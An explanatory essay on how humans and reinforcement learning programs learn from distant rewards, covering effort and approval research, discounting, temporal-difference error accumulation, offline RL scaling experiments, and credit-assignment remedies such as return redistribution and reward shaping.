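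Animals can make simple inferences about future rewards. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in which an animal first meets two signals, A and then B, with no reward. It next gets a reward after B alone. When the experimenters later present A, dopamine neurons respond to it, although A has never come before a reward. The animal must have combined two things it learned separately, that A leads to B and that B leads to a reward.

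Learning from someone else how large a distant reward is can help people keep working towards it. In the Dominican Republic, Robert Jensen (2010) found that boys in their last year of primary school greatly underestimated how much more they would earn if they finished secondary school. He gave some of them the real figures in a few sentences. Over the next four years, these boys completed on average between 0.20 and 0.35 more years of school than boys who hadn't heard the figures. The information had little effect in the poorest households, perhaps because they couldn't afford to keep a boy in school.

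A plan mainly solves credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions lead to a reward. A tutor's list of exam topics does the same by showing a student what to study, but a student who steeply discounts delayed rewards will still prefer to go out.

A plan may also help by creating rewards of its own. Once the student has worked out that chapter four is on the exam, she can decide to finish it by Friday. She will probably be pleased if she does, even with no outside reward, because she has made finishing it count as a success. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) argues that people learn efficiently towards a complicated goal by compressing it into a stable reward function, in effect a simple rule about which results count as good. Such a rule lets her learn from feedback tonight, although it may be a poor one. If she counts pages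 read, she may get better at finishing pages without learning what is in them.

### Learning to like effort

The rewards described so far come from something other than the work. In learned industriousness, the effort itself becomes rewarding, much as the light became rewarding to the monkeys through its association with juice.

The psychologist Robert Eisenberger developed this theory from experiments in which he and others rewarded effort on one task and measured it on another. Inzlicht and colleagues describe several. Rats that had to press a lever hard for food later persisted longer at running down an alley than rats that had only needed to press lightly. University students and children rewarded for difficult mental tasks later worked harder and longer on unrelated tasks than those rewarded for easy ones. The change of task is important because a rat that keeps pressing the same lever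 may only have learnt that this lever gives food.

A harder test is whether people will choose effort when they know it won't pay. Clay, Mlynski and colleagues tested this with 121 people in the laboratory in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (2022), using the same letter-matching task as the later study of smiling muscles. For about 15 minutes, one group earned more when the task was harder and their heart activity showed more effort, while the other group got random payments. Everyone then chose the difficulty of a series of sums, from 1 to 5, knowing they would get neither pay nor marks. The group that had been paid for effort chose an average level of 3.10, and the other group 2.87. The difference was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for how good people thought they were at mathematics (p = 0.029), but narrowly missed significance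 without the adjustment (p = 0.055).

The researchers repeated the experiment online with five samples totalling 1,457 people, this time paying for difficulty because they couldn't take heart measurements. Only two of the samples gave a significant result alone, but the five combined showed a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one paid for difficulty would choose the harder sums about 56 per cent of the time. People in that group also got as many sums right at each level as the others, so they weren't choosing hard sums without trying to solve them.

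The effect seems real but small, as one might expect from 15 minutes of training. Clay and colleagues admit that people may have learnt to link difficult tasks with money and kept choosing them for a while out of habit, rather than because they had come to like effort.

A later study by Hause Lin and colleagues (2024), which also paid people for choosing harder tasks and then stopped paying, had less success. It found limited evidence that people kept choosing the harder version of the same task, and mixed evidence that they did so on an unrelated one, according to *A Comment on "An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort"* (Brooker and Lo Iacono, 2025). Brooker and Lo Iacono reran the analysis and got the same answers, so a mistake in the statistics doesn't explain the weak result.

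Most of the evidence still shows that people dislike mental effort. Kukkonen and colleagues (2025) call this one of the most robust findings about human behaviour, and describe incentives as close to a prerequisite for effort. Clay and colleagues suggest that this dislike may be learnt. In their laboratory, they paid people more for working harder, whether or not it led to better answers. But schools and employers mostly reward success, and people fail more often at hard tasks. Someone who has often worked hard and failed may come to associate effort with failure, and so avoid effort.

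Effort can be a cost and a source of reward at the same time. Inzlicht and colleagues write the value of making an effort roughly as

chance of success × value of success + reward from effort − cost of effort

The reward from effort can help people keep working even when it is smaller than the unpleasantness of the work. Suppose that an evening of studying is still worth −1 to the student, but that she has learnt to get 0.6 back from the feeling of working hard. She wouldn't study for fun, because each evening still leaves her 0.4 worse off. But the monthly grade now needs to be worth only about 14, instead of 35, to keep her going.

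### Getting better at something

People may also find improvement rewarding. Researchers who study curiosity measure *learning progress* by comparing recent performance with earlier performance. A student who got 95 per cent of her probability questions right both last week and this week has made no progress, and neither has one who got 10 per cent right both times. A student who went from 40 to 60 per cent has made a lot. If progress is rewarding, people should lose interest both in what they have mastered and in what they can't learn.

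Alexandr Ten and colleagues (2021) tested this by letting people choose freely between four learning games, which ranged from very easy to impossible. In the impossible game, the right answers were random. How often people answered correctly and how fast they were improving both helped predict which game they chose. People who paid more attention to improvement were better at avoiding the impossible game. However, their choices don't prove that improving felt good, because someone who only wanted to learn as much as possible in the time available would also switch to the game where they were learning fastest.

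*Balancing the cognitive effort balance* (2022), a student thesis, notes that people prefer moderately challenging activities to easy or very difficult ones. This could be because people enjoy making progress as they learn, but it could also be because easy tasks bore them and hard ones frustrate them.

Teresa Amabile and Steven Kramer (2011) studied how people feel as they work by collecting nearly 12,000 diary entries from 238 people on creative projects. People had made some progress on 76 per cent of the days when their mood was best, and had suffered a setback on only 13 per cent of them. Good moods may also have helped people make progress, so the diaries don't show which caused which. But the projects were real and lasted weeks or months, so they are closer to the student's case than fifty sums on a screen.

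Improvement is a convenient reward because students can notice it after any practice session, without being tested. But it tends to diminish, because beginners usually improve faster than experts. A violinist in her ninth year of scales will get much less of it than she did in her first. Students can also misjudge how much they are improving. Kornell and Bjork's experiment suggests that the practice that feels most successful may not teach the most.

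### Approval, grades and pay

Much of the work that people do for distant rewards also brings some reward long before the end. An apprentice earns wages, and a student gets grades each term and may also have a parent who is visibly pleased to see them studying.

Immediate rewards may matter more for persistence than the distant goal does. Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach (2017) asked people about their New Year's resolutions, most of which served a long-term benefit such as better health. People who enjoyed carrying out their resolutions were more likely to be still doing so two months later, while how important they thought the long-term benefit was made no clear difference. This result fits very well with steep discounting of delayed rewards, though people with easier resolutions may have enjoyed them more, which would account for part of it.

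Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain's reward system might work, gives approval a much larger role. He argued in 2025 that people seldom do something unpleasant purely for a distant benefit. They usually also feel immediate pride in doing it. In his view, this pride comes from an innate reward for being liked and admired, which the brain also produces when people imagine that someone they respect would approve. The student studying alone in her room might therefore get her reward at once, because she is being the sort of person her grandmother would admire.

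This would explain why people can work for years without an audience, and why they so often enjoy telling others about their plans. Some experiments also suggest that approval motivates people. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) reviewed 128 experiments on how rewards affect people's later interest in a task. Money and prizes tended to reduce interest when people had expected them, while praise tended to increase it, at least among university students.

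But approval can't fully explain persistence. Eisenberger's theory also applies to rats, which presumably take no pride in their work. In a laboratory experiment, Clay and colleagues told people that nobody could see their answers or which sums they chose, and excluded seven people who suspected otherwise. The others still chose harder sums if they had earlier earned money for effort. The approval of an imagined audience could explain this result, but it could also explain almost any persistence, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against that explanation.

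Approval may also come too early to help. Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues (2009) asked law students how firmly they intended to make the most of their studies. When an experimenter read and acknowledged the answers, students who were committed to becoming lawyers then spent less time working on legal cases. Having someone notice their ambition seems to have given them some of the satisfaction of already being lawyers. The experiments were small, but they show how approval for announcing a plan could leave people with less reason to carry it out.

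Expected prizes can do more lasting harm. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) promised a certificate for drawing to some nursery-school children who already liked it. A week or two later, these children spent about 9 per cent of their free time drawing, compared with 17 per cent for children who had drawn without being promised anything. This is compatible with learned industriousness, under which rewards make effort more attractive, because Lepper and colleagues measured interest in the task that had earned the prize, while Clay and colleagues measured the choice of effort on a new one. A grade could make the student less fond of probability and more willing to work hard at something else.

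### Which of these the student needs

One view is that studying never becomes pleasant, so a student needs a plan, to know what the work is for, and some early reward from outside the work, such as marks, money or her parents' approval. Another view is that effort or improvement can itself become rewarding, and a student for whom it has can keep working without the plan or the outside reward.

The earned reading makes a more specific claim, that the pass is worth more to her if she has worked for it. The best-known explanation is *effort justification*, the theory that people are uncomfortable about having suffered for something dull, so they persuade themselves that it was good. *The Effect of Perceived Effort on Reward Valuation* describes an experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills in which women had to read sexual material aloud before they could join a discussion group. Those who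 read the more embarrassing material later rated the discussion more highly.

But this happens after the effort, so it can't be why a student starts. It could make a graduate treasure her certificate, or make a third-year student care more about passing than she did in her first year. For pride in an earned pass to be her reason for starting, she would have to expect it. Inzlicht and colleagues cite some evidence that people can value effort in advance. For example, people give more to a charity when the fundraising involves a five-mile run than when it involves a picnic.

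These mechanisms also make it harder to separate the readings by abolishing the exam or posting the student a certificate. If she keeps studying after the board abolishes the exam, she may love the work, or she may be acting from habit, like the stockbrokers in the city with delayed results, who showed no preference for the healthy company over the one that had crashed. Her parents may also still be pleased to see her at her desk. A better test, copied from the design Clay and colleagues used, would be whether she starts a difficult new subject that no one has set her, with the exam gone and nobody watching. Neither habit nor her parents' approval would easily explain that. If she then drops the subject when she stops improving, her reward was probably progress, but if she keeps choosing the hardest problems anyway, it was more likely the effort.

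The free certificate needs a similar change, so that nobody could ever find out she hadn't sat the exam. If she would refuse the certificate in public but accept it in private, she wanted other people to believe she had earned it. If she refuses it even in private, she seems to care about having earned it herself. Byrnes could still say she is imagining what someone she admires would think of her, and it is hard to see what she could do to prove him wrong.

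## Why reinforcement learning learns poorly from distant payoffs

A basic reinforcement learning program learns only from its own record of its actions and the rewards that followed, whereas a student can work towards an exam she has never sat because teachers and older students tell her what leads to a pass. In the hardest cases, the program gets a single reward at the end of each *episode*, or complete attempt at the task, and has to learn from many such rewards what to do at every step.

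Pignatelli and colleagues define the credit of an action as its influence on an outcome. A program can behave perfectly without estimating credit correctly. Suppose it makes ten choices, and the first alone determines whether it wins. If it always makes the right first choice, it always wins, even if it gives the other nine as much credit as the first.

An outcome can be late for two reasons. It may depend on further actions, as when a player has to pick up a key and then find the door it opens. Or it may already be settled but arrive late, like exam results in the post. Most of the student's delay is of the first kind, because the probability theory she learns in her first year only helps if she goes on to use it.

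Distant payoffs are hard to learn from for four reasons. Discounting can shrink the payoff to almost nothing, errors can build up as the program passes credit back to earlier actions, random events can hide an action's effect, and the program may never reach the payoff.

### Discounting

If we add up the weights that a program gives to all future steps, we get

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

This total is the *effective horizon*, a rough measure of how many steps ahead the program takes into account. It is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. The weights fade gradually, so a reward at the effective horizon has about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward five times as far away has less than 1 per cent.

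A violinist may practise for ten years before anyone pays to listen. If she makes one decision a day and γ is 0.99, the payoff has a weight of 0.99 to the power 3,650, or about 10⁻¹⁶. To outweigh an evening off now, it would have to be worth roughly ten million billion times as much. Neural networks usually store numbers to about seven digits or fewer, so rounding would erase a value this small when the program added it to an immediate reward of 1. For the payoff to keep half its weight, γ would have to be about 0.99981, which gives an effective horizon of more than fourteen years.

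γ applies to each step, however long a step lasts, so the same γ can cover a long period in one task and a very short one in another. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is about 100 steps, which is about five seconds for a robot that makes twenty decisions a second and nearly two years for a program that makes one decision a week.

Discounting is the easiest of the four causes to remove. But a low γ also limits the damage from errors and noise, so raising it can make learning worse.

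### Errors in temporal-difference learning

In temporal-difference learning, a program updates its estimate of one state's value using its estimate for the next state. Suppose it moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r. It then changes its estimate V(s) as follows:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The sum r + γV(s′) is the *target*. The term in brackets is the prediction error that many researchers see in dopamine neurons. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. The program can learn after every step without waiting for the outcome, but its target is partly its own estimate.

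Suppose a task has three states in a row and gives a reward of 1 after the last. The discount factor γ is 1, the learning rate α is 0.5, and every estimate starts at 0. The true value of each state is 1.

| Episodes so far | First state | Second state | Last state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

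In the first episode, only the last state's value changes, because only that state comes just before a reward. In the second episode, the middle state's value moves halfway towards the last state's 0.50. The first state's value doesn't change until the third episode, because credit moves back one step per episode.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) stated this formally in *RUDDER*. If the only reward comes at the end, a state i steps before the last gets no credit until i episodes after the first episode, and its first update is the reward multiplied by α^(i + 1). In the table, the first state's 0.13 is 0.5 cubed. With α at 0.1, the first update for a state ten steps before the last would be one hundred-billionth of the reward.

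Later episodes add to this first trace, so the tiny starting figure can mislead. When the program follows the same path every time, the number of episodes it needs grows roughly in proportion to the delay. With α at 0.1, the student's first evening would get no credit until she had sat the exam 1,095 times, and it would reach half its true value after about 11,000 exams. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that when the path varies between episodes, whether through chance or because the program is trying different actions, the number of updates needed to correct the estimates grows exponentially with the delay.

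A program can speed this up by keeping a fading record of the states it has visited, called an *eligibility trace*, and updating them all when a reward arrives. But the trace shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues kept 90 per cent of it per step in their tests, so a state 50 steps back would receive about half a per cent of the update given to the latest state.

Even when credit does get back to the start, it may be wrong. A neural network has to estimate the values of a huge number of states with one set of connections, so its estimates are never exact, and an error in one becomes part of the target for the one before. If every step adds an error ε in the same direction, the total can reach

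ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

which is the error multiplied by the effective horizon. With γ at 0.99, that is 100 times the error at each step. With γ at 0.9998, which the violinist needed, it is 5,000 times.

Errors often point in the same direction, so they add up instead of partly cancelling. A well-known reason is that many programs base the target on whichever action looks best in the next state. Suppose two actions have equal value, and the program's estimate of each is off by 1, with an equal chance of being too high or too low. Three times in four, at least one estimate is too high, and the program picks that action. The target is therefore too high by 0.5 on average. If this happens at each of 100 steps and nothing is discounted, the program overvalues the first state by about 50. Programmers can reduce this error, but not all errors come from picking the best-looking action.

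### Noise in whole outcomes

In *Monte Carlo* learning, a program waits until the episode ends and learns from the actual return instead of its own guesses. This stops errors from passing from one estimate to the next, but the return also includes the effects of everything else that happened in the episode.

Suppose an episode has T actions, and each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the return. One action also raises the return by 1, and the program has to find out which. The variances of independent noise add up, so the return has a standard deviation of √T. For the student's 1,095 evenings, that is about 33, which easily hides an effect of 1. Averaging over n episodes reduces the noise to √(T/n), which falls to 1, the size of the effect, only when n is as large as T.

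So the program needs on the order of T episodes before the effect is as large as the noise. To be fairly sure of the effect, it needs about 16 × T episodes, split equally between those with the action and those without, which makes the effect about twice its standard error. For the student, that is about 17,500 exams. If she varied what she did each evening independently of the others, she could use the same exams to judge every evening at once, but she would still need about 19 million evenings of data.

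Arjona-Medina and colleagues give a general rule for how noise reaches earlier decisions:

variance of the return = variance of the next reward + γ² × (variance from where the action leads + average variance of the return from there)

When the discount factor γ is 1, noise from any later point counts in full for every decision before it, and the variance in the student's case reaches 1,095. Lowering γ to 0.99 caps the variance at about 50, but it does so by giving almost no weight to most of the future, including the exam.

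Both problems appear in small tasks built to show them. In one, the program chooses the left or right half of a branching tree, and chance decides every turn after that. Each point on the route adds a fixed amount to a reward that arrives at the end. The program has to detect the effect of its one choice despite the randomness of all the later turns. As the trees got deeper, Monte Carlo learning fell further behind a method that moved the reward back to the choice that earned it.

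In another task, the program can walk towards a time bomb and try to defuse it, or run away. Each step towards the bomb brings a small immediate penalty, and each step away earns a small reward. If the program visits the bomb, it has an even chance of a reward of 1,000 at the end. A program using temporal-difference learning has to pass this large reward back to earlier steps accurately enough to outweigh the small ones, and learning to do so took much longer when the bomb was further away.

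Neither task used discounting, so discounting cannot explain the slow learning. But Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed the tasks to expose these weaknesses, so we can't infer from them how often learning is this slow on ordinary tasks.

A temporal-difference update includes the randomness of only one step, because a fixed estimate replaces everything after it. Pignatelli and colleagues note that learning from estimates lowers variance but introduces bias. Relying on estimates works well when they are very accurate, but a program has no accurate estimates at the start of training, when it most needs them.

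### Finding the payoff at all

All this assumes that the program sometimes reaches the payoff. In a combination lock task with H steps and two choices at each, the right choice moves the program forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. A program that chooses at random has a 1 in 2^H chance of reaching the payoff in one attempt.

The chance of reaching the end is one in 1,024 with 10 steps and about one in a million with 20. With 60 steps, a computer making a billion attempts a second would take about 37 years on average. With 256 steps, the chance is about 10⁻⁷⁷, so the program will never reach the end.

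Until a program first reaches a distant payoff, it has no success to assign credit for. Even a program that valued distant rewards as much as immediate ones, and had an excellent method of credit assignment, would learn nothing from a million failures that all earned the same reward. Pignatelli and colleagues therefore treat exploration as a separate problem. Exploration has to produce the first success, and credit assignment has to identify the actions that led to it. Experimenters often find it hard to tell which of the two has failed.

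They make a similar distinction between delayed rewards, where actions may often affect the outcome but the effect shows up late, and sparse rewards, where the outcome is nearly always the same whatever the program does. For a student who passes if she works and fails if she doesn't, the exam's reward is delayed but not sparse. The lock's reward is both delayed and sparse for a program that chooses at random.

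Random play is also an unusually bad way to open the lock. Each step has only two choices, so a wrong choice reveals the right one. A program that remembered its mistakes would make at most one per step, and could open a 256-step lock in about 33,000 moves, including those spent retracing its path from the start after each mistake. But it would have to treat reaching a new step as progress, and the reward at the end gives it no reason to do so until it has reached the end.

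### A billion examples

In many areas of AI, more data and larger networks have solved problems that once looked fundamental. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether scaling up in this way would also solve the problem of distant payoffs. They used *offline* reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try out actions itself.

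The experiments used four hard tasks with simulated robots. In one, a robot arm has to move eight cubes to set positions. In two others, the arm plays Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button also switches the lights next to it, on grids of 4 by 5 and 4 by 6. In the last, a humanoid robot has to walk through a giant maze. For each task, the researchers recorded up to one billion *transitions*, or single steps from one state to the next, which is about a thousand times the usual amount. The recorded robots did random jobs, such as moving a cube somewhere or pressing buttons in any order, so the program had to combine pieces of behaviour to reach a goal.

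The researchers removed as many other difficulties as they could. They gave the program exact positions instead of camera images and left out test goals that might require it to go beyond its data. They also set γ to 0.999, so a goal 1,000 steps away kept more than a third of its weight.

They compared four standard methods. Flow behavioural cloning imitates the recordings. Implicit Q-learning and SAC+BC use temporal-difference learning but keep the program close to actions that appear in the data. Contrastive reinforcement learning learns which states tend to come later in the recordings, without using temporal-difference learning. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each method reached the goal. The first three columns are for one billion transitions, and the maze column is for 100 million.

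| Method | Eight cubes | 4 × 5 puzzle | 4 × 6 puzzle | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow behavioural cloning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 0 | 19 | 12 | 17 |
| Contrastive reinforcement learning | 0 | 19 | 12 | 76 |
| SAC+BC | 0 | 16 | 16 | 36 |

More data often made no difference. On the smaller puzzle, implicit Q-learning scored 8 per cent with one million transitions, 20 per cent with ten million, 20 per cent with 100 million and 19 per cent with a billion. With a billion transitions, the program reached one of the five test goals 97 per cent of the time and never reached the other four, so its 19 per cent score came from having learnt one goal rather than from slow progress on the whole puzzle.

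Larger networks were not enough either. Park and colleagues trained SAC+BC with networks up to 35 times larger, the largest of which had 591 million parameters and took eight days to train. This helped somewhat on some tasks, but performance often levelled off and sometimes fell. The networks still couldn't master the tasks, especially the one with eight cubes. They also tried nine other kinds of change, including different network designs, slower learning rates and five times as much training, but none helped across all four tasks.

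The recordings contained the information the programs needed, but the standard methods failed to use it. The same methods could learn easier versions of the tasks, with two cubes or a smaller puzzle, from recordings made in the same way. Other methods also made progress on the hard tasks from the same billion transitions.

Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks. The maze results fit the idea that temporal-difference errors build up, because the method that avoids temporal-difference learning did best of the four, though its score varied greatly between training runs. The cube results fit this idea less well, because flow behavioural cloning also scored zero, even though it doesn't estimate values and so can't suffer from errors in them.

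The researchers suggest a second explanation, which is that even a program with perfect values has to learn which action to take for every combination of present state and goal, and this gets more complicated as the goal gets further away. Someone who knows every street near home may still not know which way to turn for an address across the city. On the cube task, SAC+BC still scored zero when values were passed back in longer jumps, but the imitating program's score rose from zero to 27 per cent when it aimed for nearer subgoals.

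### The combination-lock experiment

The robot tasks mix several difficulties, so Park and colleagues used a combination lock to isolate errors in values. The program again had two choices at each position, and the wrong one sent it back to the start. Each step had a reward of −1 until the program reached the end, so with the right choices the value of each position is minus the number of steps left.

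Their experiment rules out the other three causes. Rewards were not discounted, because γ was 1. The same choice always had the same result, so there was no noise. The program didn't have to explore, because its data included both right and wrong choices at every position.

One study compared two versions of DQN, a standard method that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The 1-step version updates each estimate using the next reward and the estimate for the next position. The 64-step version adds up the rewards from 64 steps and then adds the estimate for the position it has reached. On a lock with 4,096 positions, the 1-step version has to pass value back through about 4,096 estimates, one after another, while the 64-step version needs only 64.

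The researchers tested locks with between 256 and 4,096 positions. As the locks got longer, the success rate of the 1-step version fell faster. Both versions' estimates were about equally far from their targets, but the 1-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end of the lock.

This is what we would expect if errors accumulate. If someone cuts each plank to match the previous one rather than the original, every plank will match its neighbour even when the last is clearly too long. A programmer who checks only whether the estimates match their targets may therefore see nothing wrong.

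As with the robots, neither a larger network nor slower learning helped the 1-step version much. The 64-step version did much better with the default network size. This is good evidence that the number of times a program builds one estimate on another matters in itself, at least for this kind of method.

The two versions learnt from different data, however. The 64-step version needs recordings of 64 consecutive steps, so half of its recordings showed 64 right choices and half showed 64 wrong ones. The 1-step version did even worse when it learnt from these recordings, so the difference in data doesn't explain its poor results. But random play would produce 64 right choices in a row only once in about 18 billion billion tries. The longer updates worked well partly because the researchers, who knew the combination, had supplied the good runs.

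### What the offline results leave open

These experiments show that several standard offline methods can fail on long tasks even with plenty of good data, and that more data and larger networks may not help. They don't show that offline learning has to fail. Park and colleagues accept that a much larger network with a very low learning rate might eventually open the longest locks, and they cite theoretical work suggesting that long horizons need not be a fundamental barrier.

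Park and colleagues did not test online learning, in which programs can act for themselves and which includes much of the work on training language models by reinforcement learning. An offline program that overrates an action has no way to find out. An online program will probably try the action, get a disappointing result and lower its estimate, so some errors may correct themselves before they spread. But an online program has to find the payoff itself, whereas the offline program's recordings already included it. Park and colleagues also did not test offline programs that learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it.

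It is also unclear how far a program can safely shorten the problem. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) describes tasks in which a program that learns only from short stretches of experience will choose badly, however much data it has. In one, a greedy action earns 1 point at every step but leads to a large penalty at the end. Suppose the student gets 1 point for each evening out, but loses 100 points when the results arrive if she has gone out even once. A program that adds up rewards over only the 31 evenings before the results will score going out every night at 31 and staying in at 0. With the penalty included, going out every night scores −69.

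Park's 64-step version could avoid this problem because it adds an estimate of everything that comes after the 64th step, which lets the penalty count against the earlier evenings. Another of the examples is harder to solve. The first choice decides the final result, but the steps in between look the same either way, and the program sees only short recordings that begin after the choice. Nidadala and Guthi prove that no method restricted to those recordings can reliably tell which choice was right. The student would have the same trouble if she tried to choose a subject by watching other people study for a month.

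## Methods that bridge the delay, and what today's AI agents can do

Park's 64-step program opened longer locks because it built far fewer estimates on top of one another. Other methods keep every step but give some of the reward earlier, or work back from the outcome to the actions that probably produced it. Most of these ideas are older than today's language models, and in 2026 researchers adapted several of them to train such models.

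### Taking longer steps

The 64-step program used a *multi-step return*, which for n steps is

Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(state after n steps)

With n at 30, a program learning from the student's record would pass the exam result back through 37 estimates instead of 1,095. But each update would include the noise of 30 evenings instead of one, along with mistakes unrelated to the action being evaluated. If the students in the recordings wasted most of their first month, the return for opening the book on the first evening would include the wasted evenings that followed.

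Multi-step returns help a program estimate how good a state is, but the program still has to choose actions that lead to a distant goal. A *hierarchical* program splits this choice between two parts, one that picks a nearby subgoal, such as finishing chapter four, and another that picks the actions to reach it.

Park and colleagues combined multi-step returns with subgoals in a method they call SHARSA. One network, trained to imitate the recordings, proposes several states that the robot might reach n steps later. A second network scores each proposed state by how well the recorded robots did after reaching it, and the program aims for the state with the highest score. A third network, also trained to imitate the recordings, chooses the movement. Because the scores are based on what the recorded robots did next, they avoid the overestimates that come from always assuming the best-looking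 action.

Multi-step returns alone improved results on many tasks, and subgoals alone helped on others, including the eight-cube task. SHARSA, counting a variant that also scores individual movements, was the only method with appreciable success on all four tasks. It didn't master them, even with a billion transitions, and more data didn't always improve its results.

SHARSA reduces the problem but does not remove it. The violinist's ten years still contain about 120 steps of thirty days, and errors can build up over those steps as they did over single days. Park and colleagues leave open whether there is a simple way to add more levels.

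### When the pieces leave out the answer

In January 2026, Nidadala and Guthi argued that this whole family of methods, including multi-step returns and hierarchies, has a shared limit. They call a problem H-sufficient if any two policies (rules for choosing actions) that look the same in every recording of H steps also earn the same return over the full episode. If a problem is not H-sufficient, more data may not help a program that sees only H-step recordings tell a good policy from a bad one.

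SHARSA doesn't quite fit this description because, like the 64-step program, it adds an estimate of what follows each segment. One of their examples is still awkward for it, because two routes differ in a way that the program's description of the states leaves out.

In a simple example, two colleges give identical lectures, but only one can award the qualification, which is worth 1. A program records which lectures each student has attended but not where, and half the students in its data went to each college. Halfway through the course, the program's estimate is 0.5 for everyone, so it also gives 0.5 to each choice of college. In Nidadala and Guthi's version, the recordings also leave out the first choice. Restoring it wouldn't help a program that learns in thirty-day steps, because the estimate at the end of the first step would still be 0.5. A program that learned from complete courses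 would immediately give 1 to the college that awards the qualification and 0 to the other.

The argument is right, but it applies to fewer methods than its wording suggests. Longer steps are safe if the program's description of each state includes everything that the later payoff depends on, which ordinary temporal-difference learning also requires. This condition was easy to meet for Park's robots because the researchers gave them exact positions, but a description of a person's life would be much harder to complete.

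### Moving the reward to where it was earned

Arjona-Medina and colleagues built their branching tree and time bomb to test a different remedy, called *return redistribution*, which keeps every step but changes when the reward arrives. A network is trained on the records of many finished episodes to predict the final reward from an episode's record so far. The change in the prediction at each step then becomes the reward for that step.

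If the reward for a pass is 100, the network might predict 40 before the student's first evening. The prediction rises to 70 after the evening when she understands probability, stays at 70 after the evening when she falls asleep over her notes, and reaches 100 when she passes. The program therefore gives a reward of 40 at the start, 30 for understanding probability, nothing for falling asleep and 30 on the day of the exam. These rewards still add up to 100. Every complete attempt gets the same total as before, so the best policy is also the same, provided there is no discounting.

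If the predictions were perfect, the program could judge each action by its immediate reward, because later rewards would average zero. This removes the long chain of estimates. But the network can only learn to predict success from episodes that include some successes, so redistribution doesn't help a program reach its first one. It can also reward signs of success instead of its causes. If the records contain the student's mock exam marks but not what she understood, the prediction will jump when a good mark arrives, and the reward will go to taking the mock exam instead of to the studying that earned the mark.

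### Judging actions in hindsight

In 2019, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed asking how much more likely an action becomes once we know how things turned out. Their method, *hindsight credit assignment*, multiplies the later reward by

probability of the action, given the outcome / ordinary probability of the action

Suppose that students at a certain point in the course do a practice paper on 20 per cent of evenings, while those who go on to pass do one on 40 per cent. The ratio is 2, so the practice paper gets twice the ordinary credit. If sharpening pencils is equally common among those who pass and those who fail, its ratio is 1, and if falling asleep is rarer among those who pass, its ratio is below 1. The ratio doesn't fall just because the exam is far off, so an evening in the first year can get as much credit as the evening before the exam.

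Bayes' rule also gives this number as the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. If 30 per cent of students at this point go on to pass, but 60 per cent of those who do the practice paper pass, the ratio is again 2. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *GraphHCA* that this ratio is far easier to estimate when each action always has the same result, because the program then needs only one number for each state, its chance of success.

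Both forms of the ratio measure association. If the students who do practice papers are also the ones who sleep well, the program will credit the papers with some of the effect of sleep, unless its description of the state includes sleep.

### Adding rewards that cancel out

A teacher who knows the course could give the student something each term for being on track. The danger is that she would start working for the teacher's reward and forget about the exam. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of extra reward can't change which policy is best. In *potential-based shaping*, someone gives each state a number Φ (phi), its potential, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

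γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In a three-term course with γ = 0.9, for example, the potential starts at 2. If the student works, it rises to 5 after one term and 8 after two. If she idles, it falls to 1 after one term and stays there after two. In either case, it is 0 when the course ends. The table shows the extra reward for each term and their discounted total.

| | Term one | Term two | Term three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
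| Working | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 | 0.9 × 0 − 8 = −8 | 2.5 + 1.98 − 6.48 = −2 |
| Idling | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | −1.1 − 0.09 − 0.81 = −2 |

The totals are equal because whatever she gains on reaching a state she loses again on leaving it. If we write out the three terms in full, everything in the middle cancels:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

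The final state has a potential of 0, so shaping changes the total return only by −Φ(s₀), which is the same for both plans because she starts in the same state. Suppose working earns a good pass worth 10 at the end of the third term, and idling earns a bare pass worth 3. Working returns 8.1 and idling 2.43 without shaping, compared with 6.1 and 0.43 with it, so working is better by 5.67 either way. But with shaping, a learner sees a difference of 3.6 after one term, instead of seeing none until the third.

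The proof holds for any potential, so a poor choice can slow learning but doesn't change the objective. The ideal potential is the true value of each state. Every best action would then earn exactly 0 after shaping and every worse action less than 0, so the program would have to look only one step ahead. Anyone who knew the true values wouldn't need to train the program, so in practice people use rough guesses. A plain bonus for each evening at the desk can change the objective, and a program may come to pursue the bonus for its own sake.

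Shaping also can't make an impatient student study. With a discount factor of 0.99 per evening, her best plan was to go out, and it still is after shaping. The monthly grade worth 35 got her to work because nobody took it back later. Shaping only helps with credit assignment, so a programmer who thinks the program is too short-sighted has to change γ or the reward itself.

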